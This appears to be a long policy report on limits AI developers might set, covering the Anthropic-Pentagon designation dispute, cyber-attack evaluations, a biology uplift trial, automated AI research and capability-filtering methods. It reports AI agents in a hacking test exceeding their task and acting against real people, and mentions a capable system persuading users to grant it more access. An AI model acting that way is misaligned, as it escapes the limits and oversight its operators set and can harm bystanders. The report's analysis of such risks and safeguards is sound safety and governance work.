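| Evidence of risk | No articulable basis to suspect sabotage | Enough, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send altered updates |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government was responding to failed negotiations |
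| Fair process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Urgent national security needs excused the lack of process |

Lin doubted that the government's stated reasons were genuine. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment, although the department's regulations assign that job to a different under secretary. He finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, the day after the designation became final, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and said it feared a "poisoned" update instead. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has deployed it.

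Under her ruling, the department can choose its suppliers and doesn't have to buy Claude, but it cannot punish a company for criticising it.

The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with what Anthropic could do before delivery. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop it performing certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the judges read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

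This reading could affect any developer that trains refusals into a model. A company that supplies the department with a model trained to decline targeting requests has designed that model not to do something the department may want, and on the majority's view a good motive is no defence. A company that never builds a separate targeting module is probably safer, because it hasn't restricted anything it delivers. However, the ruling concerned Anthropic's conduct, and courts have yet to test that distinction.

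Henderson had already expressed doubts at the May hearing. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings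 for the executive. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer are more cautious: they say such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed, but think this one has a better chance than most.

While the ruling stands, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it.

### Who should decide

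The government argues first that the people who decide what the armed forces may do should be politicians, whom voters can remove, rather than Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use can limit defence policy in ways Congress chose not to, and the next supplier may set different limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Commanders also need to know beforehand what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's limits leave many cases unclear, such as whether it is mass surveillance to search the phone records of everyone who was near an embassy, or whether a drone is autonomous if an officer marks a vehicle and the drone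 then loses its radio link and attacks anyway. A commander may have to answer such questions in the middle of an operation.

Michael says Anthropic made this worse in December 2025, when its leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The department could not plan a missile defence that depended on such a call.

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. It therefore has to trust the company that trains them. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raises some concerns about the supplier's reliability.

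Anthropic replies that it was deciding what to sell, not what the military may do. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two limits had applied throughout the relationship, including when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Several former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

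A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. It can set limits based on that knowledge without taking control of the customer's decisions, just as a lift manufacturer can set a limit of eight passengers without taking control of the building. This defence works well for autonomous weapons as long as the objection is that the model is unreliable, but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic was also making a judgement about rights. For surveillance, the company has to rely on its freedom to turn down work, and on the fact that an "any lawful use" clause commits it to uses that become lawful only after it has signed.

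The democratic argument supports the department's freedom to look for another supplier, but it doesn't establish that a supplier must agree to every lawful use. People can refuse to make things that the state may lawfully buy. The argument from certainty is stronger, and the practical answer is to settle the limits before deployment and grant no exceptions by telephone. Commanders can plan for a fixed limit, even though it may exclude some useful work.

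The two sides may also have been further apart than their public statements suggested. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a department spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That phrase doesn't exclude weapons that choose their own targets, because an officer who launches a hundred drones is involved even if he hasn't decided on any of the attacks. The department would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's limits only if it wanted no such weapons.

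### What "any lawful use" leaves open

Hegseth's January memorandum covers any company that sells AI services to the department, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand if they want its business. OpenAI made its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about what OpenAI agreed to.

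A safety layer could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract. A filter that blocks autonomous targeting works even when the supplier can't see the prompts, whereas Anthropic's limits depended on the department complying with them. But if the contract allows every lawful use, the department can object whenever the filter blocks a lawful one. The supplier may then have to remove that part of the filter, which would then catch only unlawful uses and accidents.

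Anyone comparing two suppliers' terms needs to know whether any of the limits go further than the law. A promise to follow existing surveillance law may mean the law on the day of signing or the law as it changes, and the two could differ greatly after a few years. It also matters who runs the filter and who decides whether a use is lawful when the parties disagree.

The clause that the department demanded from Anthropic concerned the use of Claude. Accepting such a clause doesn't by itself oblige a company to build anything new, so the company could still decline to make a targeting module or tune a model on strike records. A rule against building certain capabilities can therefore remain in force under a contract that removes the company's use restrictions, unless the government tries to compel the work.

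### Testing a rule on four requests

The following draft is illustrative. It combines rules against building certain things with a few restrictions on use:

> We will not build or tune a model to select people, or vehicles or buildings that may contain people, as targets. We will not connect a model to a weapon that attacks such targets unless a person approves each attack, after seeing the evidence and with enough time and authority to refuse. These limits apply however accurate the model is. We may build defences against missiles and other uncrewed objects if the defences pass realistic tests agreed in advance and a person can switch them off. We may supply general models for other lawful military work, but customers may not use them in autonomous weapons that attack people or for mass surveillance of our own country's residents. We will tell customers in writing which tasks we have trained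 a model to refuse. During an operation, we will not grant exceptions, alter a model or withdraw it. If a customer cannot accept these terms, we will help it move to another supplier.

The promises about refusals and changes address the fear of hidden restrictions, but they may not satisfy the D.C. Circuit majority, because Anthropic had also stated its two limits openly.

Suppose an army asks for logistics software that forecasts its need for fuel and spare parts and plans deliveries. The rule allows this, even if some of the lorries carry shells. A company that objects to contributing to any killing would have to refuse nearly all military work, which is a consistent position but a much broader rule. If the army later wants the same software to work out which enemy bridges to destroy, the developer must decline to build that version. The planning skill is almost identical, but people may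 be on the bridges. An officer could still ask a general model the same question and make the decision himself.

Intelligence summaries are harder to judge. The rule allows a general model to condense a thousand intercepted messages into two pages, but it forbids tuning the model to end each summary with a list of people to attack. The general model may still produce such a list if an officer asks for one. An officer who approves 200 names at 20 seconds each will finish in about 67 minutes, having seriously considered very few of them.

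The draft doesn't fully solve this problem. Its approval clause applies when a model is connected to a weapon, but here the officer orders the strikes himself. A developer can design the summaries to link each claim to its source and show contrary evidence. That helps an officer who wants to check, but the developer can't make him check. On a classified network, the developer may also be unable to tell whether the messages came from a foreign army or from the country's own residents.

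A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each interception. If it selects and attacks incoming missiles by itself, it is an autonomous weapon under the definition used so far, and a simple ban would cover it. The principle that a person should make any decision to kill gives little reason for banning it, because its target is an object. Reliability is still important, since the system might mistake an airliner for a missile. The draft therefore allows the system only after realistic tests, and only against uncrewed objects. If the customer later wants it to fire at crewed aircraft, a person must approve each attack. A chatbot company may have little to offer here, because specialised tracking software is likely to be faster and easier to test.

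Finally, the department asks for a drone that picks its own targets. The draft requires the developer to refuse, however accurate the drone is. The department will reply that an enemy can jam the link between the drone and its operator, so a drone that needs approval may fail exactly when soldiers depend on it. The developer should admit this disadvantage of refusing instead of claiming that the weapon would never be useful.

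The department could also break the contract and have another contractor build the drone around the company's general vision model, and the company probably wouldn't find out. The company could prevent this by not selling the vision model to the military at all, but it would then also be refusing people who want it for inspecting aircraft engines or finding survivors after an earthquake.

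## Automated hacking, biological design and AI research

A company that refuses to build a target-selection module gives up little else. It gives up more by refusing to build capabilities in hacking, biology or AI research, where the harmful skill is usually also the useful one. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it and then show that it is real, which often means triggering it on purpose. An attacker takes the same steps but skips the repair. A biologist updating a vaccine needs to predict how the virus may change, and a researcher who wants AI to look for hidden faults in other AI systems needs a model that can run machine-learning experiments.

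Developers also sell these skills together in one product. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists leading results in software engineering, science and professional work alongside a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the next version as "a new standard for professional work". A flat ban on attack skill would rule out much of what customers buy such a model for. A workable rule has to identify the parts that a developer can refuse to build without giving up the rest.

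### How far automated attacks have come

Skilled attackers are scarce, and a model that can do their work would let a criminal gang or a hostile state attack many more organisations at once. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But "AI-assisted" could mean anything from drafting a fake email to running the whole intrusion.

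The best public evidence on whole intrusions comes from AISI, which measures how far a model gets through a simulated company network without human help. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack mentioned earlier, runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by AISI describes the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises in single skills, which no model could complete before April 2025.

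| Date of report | Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
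| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Luck could account for much of the rise from three to six, since each version had only ten attempts. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish. AISI notes that a developer can change a model's abilities considerably without launching a new model. A company that tests only before launches would miss such a change.

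AISI also estimates how fast this skill is growing. It works out how long each of its shorter tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing slightly less than threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

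These estimates are least reliable for the newest models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. The latest models solve nearly all of them, so AISI can tell that the models have improved but not by how much.

The early networks were also easy targets because nobody defended them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over five hours on its first try. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments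 and built their own tools.

The result has several limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and no security team was watching. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach some internal systems without having to break into them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

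Results are more moderate in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class.

### Early access for defenders, or no attack training

A developer can respond by building the capability and giving it to defenders first, or by not training a model to carry out complete attacks. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* calls the programme Project Glasswing and describes it as an alliance with rival AI labs and other companies.

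Defenders get a head start, limited to roughly the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so the same lag would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. UK agencies have also warned that open-weight models may reach comparable ability in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Price won't be much of an obstacle for attackers. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither model finished.

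Some sceptics think that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some of them. But it does suggest that restricting access to one model for a few months makes less difference once a rival has released something similar.

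Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody installs the fix. Early access goes mostly to companies that write software, but the victims are often organisations that only run it. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Haigh admits that none of this advice is new, so organisations that have ignored it for years may well fail to use the head start too.

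A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by teaching a model to find and repair flaws without rewarding it for taking over a network. But Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones even though Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, so leaving out the reward may reduce a model's skill at complete attacks only slightly. Complete attacks are also useful to defenders. Many companies pay experts to break into their networks, because small weaknesses that are harmless separately can be disastrous when combined.

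Developers should combine the two policies by giving defenders early access to flaw-finding and not rewarding general models for complete attacks. They should refuse more firmly to train models in the narrower skill of avoiding detection. Nobody was monitoring the network in any of AISI's successful runs, so an alert security team remains the biggest obstacle that the models haven't yet faced in these tests. Training a model to stay hidden would help remove that obstacle. Repairing software doesn't require stealth. Irregular already tests evasion separately from finding and exploiting flaws, so a developer can check whether the skill is growing. The main legitimate users are professionals who test whether a security team notices them, and a restricted version can serve them.

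A rule should also cover the developer's own tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps, went beyond their task during a hacking test and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and started monitoring runs as they happened.

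The following draft is illustrative:

> We will not reward a general model for carrying out an attack from first access to control of a network, or for avoiding detection. We may train it to find and repair flaws, and to demonstrate a flaw on an isolated copy of the software. Before each round of training, we will publish the level of performance on test networks, with and without defenders, at which we will pause. Above that level, only vetted defenders may use the capability, and only on systems they own or have permission to test. Agents in training or testing will have no open internet access, and a person with the power to stop high-risk runs will watch them. We will report the flaws we find to whoever maintains the software, and publish how many still need repair after 90 days.

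The first sentence alone would not have prevented Mythos Preview, but the pause would have if Anthropic had set the threshold at, say, one complete attack in ten attempts, since the model completed three. Vetting is necessary because refusals sometimes fail. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and restricted its release, yet by OpenAI's figures the model still complies with 8.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards. The count of unrepaired flaws shows whether the head start is being used. If most flaws are still open after 90 days, the company has a reason to delay wider release.

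The draft disadvantages small security firms, which may wait weeks for approval while a criminal uses an open-weight model without needing any. A developer can reduce this unfairness by letting every customer use the repair functions on their own code.

### What novices did in a laboratory

In biology, a chat model might help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen that experts already know how to make. There is strong evidence that models have this knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on a set of AISI biology questions, and the leading models now score far higher. But laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong.

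In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial, the largest of its kind. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work.

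The participants used a harmless stand-in to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

AI did help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility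 of AI having no effect or even reducing the chance of success.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

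### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Its designers expected 18.8% of the group without AI and 40.4% of the group with it to finish the core sequence. Forecasters and subject experts predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Using a model of the core sequence, the researchers estimated that AI made completion 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the sequence unaided, an estimated 87 would do so with AI, though anything from 46 to 155 is plausible. The researchers can probably rule out a very large effect for these participants and AI models, but not an effect large enough to worry a government.

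Newer models may help more. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and nobody used a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems with specialised biological training that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, the task on which the participants' models did worst. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. None of this proves that today's models would give substantial help. The doubling times for hacking don't apply to biology, because a model can try an attack a thousand times in a simulation, while a novice has to wait for cells to grow.

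The trial also excluded experts. A trained biologist may get more from the same model than a novice, because she can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, or she may get less, because she already knows most of the information it can provide. A trial with novices can't show which is true.

In other respects the trial was easier than reality. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial therefore does not show that the nine people who finished could have made a weapon.

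### Chat models and biological design models

A chat model explains, plans and troubleshoots in ordinary language. A biological design model learns from DNA, proteins or other biological data, and predicts what a sequence does or proposes a new one. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The difference matters for rules because a chat model could increase the number of people who can make something already known, while a design model could help a capable laboratory make something worse than anything known. The design model would be almost useless to a beginner who can't carry out the design. Hong and colleagues tested only general chat models, so their result is not evidence that design models are safe.

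A developer can more easily leave dangerous capabilities out of a biological design model than a chat model, because a design model has a narrower purpose. For example, a developer can train a model to design industrial enzymes without training it to make a virus more contagious. Harmless and dangerous capabilities are harder to separate in a chat model, since the advice that helps a student keep cells alive would help almost anyone who grows cells. A developer can still leave some biological data out of a chat model's training and decline to reward the model for giving hands-on guidance with dangerous pathogens.

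But some design work is inherently dual-use. A vaccine manufacturer wants to know which changes would let a virus escape its current vaccine, and someone who wanted to cause that escape could use the same prediction. A "never build" rule would deny the manufacturer a model that makes these predictions. A rule that permits the model for a stated purpose must require that both the model and its predictions be kept secure.

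The distinction may also fade, because an AI agent can operate a design model for a user who couldn't run it alone, or send instructions to automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold once someone adds such tools. A rule on biology therefore has to cover both what a model has learned and what it is connected to.

> We will not train any model to make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist vaccines and treatments. We may train a model to predict such changes for public-health work if an outside biosafety panel approves the project and only named researchers can use the model on secure machines. We will never publish its parameters. We will not reward a general model for guiding people through laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. No model may order biological materials or run laboratory equipment unless a qualified person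 has approved the experiment. At least once a year, we will fund an independent trial with novices and another with trained biologists. We will publish beforehand how large an increase in success we regard as dangerous, and if a trial can't rule out an increase of that size, we will keep our strictest safeguards.

The last sentence puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer had chosen a doubling as the dangerous increase, it would have had to keep its strictest safeguards despite the unimpressive headline result, because the interval in the 2025 trial reaches 2.62. If it had chosen a tripling, it could have relaxed them, which is why it has to pick the number first.

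Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Until trial results are available, a developer has to rely on cheaper tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, which may overstate the danger. Keeping unnecessary safeguards for a few months inconveniences legitimate biologists, but they can ask for an exemption.

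### The automated researcher

Developers mostly describe dangerous hacking and biology skills as unwanted by-products of useful ones, but they openly pursue automated AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

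Anthropic's figure calls for some caution because the company reported it about itself and used its own models to make the ratings, and because Claude's "leading" took place under human supervision. The trend is still believable. AISI calculates from the results of METR, a research non-profit, that the length of software tasks a model can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Zero Energy test also gives some independent evidence of research ability, because the models had to invent and test their own techniques.

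Barnett argues that governments should prevent anyone from training a model that can automate AI research, even if the model couldn't cause a catastrophe itself. Better methods already cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates he cites. Human researchers find most of these methods, and few people can do the work, so a government could slow AI down by restricting these researchers. If models did the research, the government would have to control every group of chips that could run such a model. Barnett also expects companies to underestimate the danger, because a research assistant looks much less alarming than a model that can design a weapon.

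Expert opinion partly supports him. Saeri and colleagues grouped AI development with other dangerous capabilities, and their experts rated that group as the most severe risk. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. However, the group also includes deception, weapons design and hacking, so it is unclear how much of the concern was about AI research.

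### Does safety research speed up too?

Supporters of automation reply that the same models will speed up AI safety research, and that a company that refused to build them would lose this help. There is evidence that AI can take over some laborious parts of the work. The persuasion study, for example, used a model to check far more factual claims than human fact-checkers could have. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws.

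Both examples involve tasks whose results people can check. It is harder to check whether a new training method has made a model honest or has only taught it to appear honest. Capability research usually has clearer feedback, since a higher score on a coding test is good evidence of better coding. Automation may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. Anthropic's 26% figure isn't evidence either way, because it covers all research and doesn't separate out safety work.

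If automation speeds up safety research less than other AI research, a company putting the same effort into safety will have done less safety work by the time a dangerous capability arrives. Suppose a company does 20 researcher-years of safety work each year, and the capability is five years away. Without automation, it will have done 100 researcher-years of safety work by then. If automation makes all research five times as fast, the capability arrives after one year, and the company has still done the equivalent of 100. But if safety research becomes only three times as fast while the capability still arrives after one year, the company has done the equivalent of 60. To get back to 100, it would have to put two-thirds more effort into safety.

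Even in the equal case, legislators, auditors and hospitals would not speed up, so they would have one year to prepare instead of five. The reply is convincing only if a company deliberately gives safety more of the automated work, or uses a lead over its rivals to slow down near the end. A company that relies on this argument should publish how much computing power it uses for automated safety research.

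### A ban, a limit on autonomy or a limit on share

A ban on training models that can automate AI research would remove the danger most reliably, if everyone obeyed it. But AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and interpreting experiments. A company that refused to train models in these skills would have to stop improving its general models, while rivals could continue. Barnett's own plan, which belongs with wider proposals to cap general capability, relies on governments to limit training everywhere and monitor the chips. One company can't achieve much of this with its own rule, but it can ban the last step, in which a model designs and trains its successor without any human decisions.

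**A limit on autonomy** restricts what a model may do without a person's approval. Stix and colleagues count AI research among the high-stakes settings for AI and recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. A research agent that analyses results doesn't need permission to start a large training run or copy a model's parameters. The company's computers can enforce this limit, so it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a policy. Stix and colleagues also warn that a very capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access, which is a reason to have somebody outside the project approve such requests.

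The limit is less effective when reviewers get tired. An employee who receives hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them without much thought, like the officer with 200 names to approve. The limit works better if it applies to a few consequential actions and leaves the agent free to do the rest.

**A limit on share** would cap the proportion of research that models do without human direction, for example at 25%. It addresses the danger that people gradually stop understanding their own company's research even though they sign every approval. But a company can easily manipulate the proportion. If models direct 30 of its 100 projects, adding 50 trivial projects directed by humans lowers the share from 30% to 20% without changing what the models do. A count of projects also ignores that one important project can matter more than a hundred minor ones. Measuring the share by computing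 power instead would make it harder to manipulate, because trivial projects use little computing power.

The limit on autonomy is the best basis for a rule that a company can adopt now. The share is more useful as a published warning sign, and the narrow ban covers the case where approvals would become meaningless.

> A person must set the aim of every research project. An employee outside the project must give approval before a model starts a training run above a size we publish, changes the tests or monitoring that apply to it or to other models, copies model parameters, or obtains more computing power. Before we use a model's discovery in training, a researcher must explain in writing how it works and what might go wrong. No model may design and train its successor without these human decisions. Every three months, we will publish the share of our research computing power that goes to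 work without day-to-day human direction, and the share that goes to safety. An outside auditor will check both figures. If the undirected share passes 25%, we will not let it rise further until the auditor and the board's safety committee have reported on whether our staff still understand the research.

Requiring a written explanation will slow the company down more than anything else in the draft. Machine learning has often produced useful discoveries that nobody could explain, and the company would have to leave these unused while a competitor adopted them. The company could allow exceptions for small models, where a mistake would do little harm.

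The 25% figure is arbitrary, and a company could reasonably choose another, but it should choose before it gets close. Anthropic's own count rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a period in which a safety committee that met twice a year might have discussed the subject once. That count measures work that Claude leads under supervision, not undirected computing power.

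## Keeping a capability out of a model and checking that it is absent

Suppose a company has promised not to build a model that can help make a pathogen more contagious, but some of the billions of documents it plans to train on explain what makes pathogens contagious. Its engineers can leave those documents out, withhold certain tasks and rewards during training, limit the tools the finished model can use, build a narrower model, or try to remove the knowledge after training. They then have to check whether this worked, and they need to know what a failed test proves, because a model that fails may still have the capability.

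### Leaving out data

Nobody can read billions of documents, so data filtering depends on software. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further inspection. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

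The team trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged.

If a harmless article contains two dangerous sentences, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep both or lose the article. In a follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead replaced individual tokens with a blank marker. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology.

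| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Share removed | 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining, 9.36% in a short final stage | 3% to 50% of tokens in trials of different settings |
| Target knowledge | No better than chance when the model judged each answer separately | About chance on two medical exams |
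| Other knowledge | No loss observed | Slight loss in biology, none noticeable elsewhere |
| Resistance to retraining | Up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected after training | 13 times as many tokens to recover as an unlearned model, or 1.5 times with document filtering |

Rathi and Radford also calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model with about one 7,000th of the usual computing power. Matching their largest document-filtered model would take about one 30th. When asked about bone cysts, a filtered model replied that they "are a type of bacteria".

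Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study by an Anthropic team, along with the work of O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that filtering whole documents suppresses knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the two experiments in the table gave different results for how well document filtering withstands retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training, while Rathi and Radford found an advantage of only 1.5 times. The teams removed different subjects and used models of different sizes. They also measured recovery differently, O'Brien and colleagues mainly by answers to questions and Rathi and Radford by how well the model predicted medical text. Given these differences, a developer shouldn't assume that its own filter will provide a tenfold advantage.

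Even in the better result, the barrier is modest. The retraining attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run it could easily run a longer one. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data. The experiment used harmless stand-in material, whose makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, though these also covered other subjects.

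O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make a model even harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the knowledge. It didn't clearly help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better.

### What a filter misses and what it discards

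A hypothetical company has 10 billion documents, of which 1 million are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore leaves 50,000 harmful documents in the training data and discards about 100 million harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the discarded documents are harmful.

The company could have a second classifier check everything the filter flagged, or it could make the original filter stricter.

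| Filter | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 50,000 | 100 million |
| The same, plus a second check that confirms 95% of the harmful documents and 10% of the harmless ones | 97,500 | 10 million |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 10,000 | 500 million |

The second check saves 90 million harmless documents but nearly doubles the number of harmful ones that get through. No setting improves both figures, so the company needs a better classifier to do that.

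A filter for dangerous biology will mostly make mistakes about other biology, so the 100 million documents wrongly removed out of 10 billion won't be spread evenly across subjects. If the collection has 200 million harmless documents on biology and medicine, and 80 million of the false alarms fall among them, the model loses 40% of its harmless material on those subjects. An average score across all subjects could hide this, so the company should test the neighbouring subjects separately.

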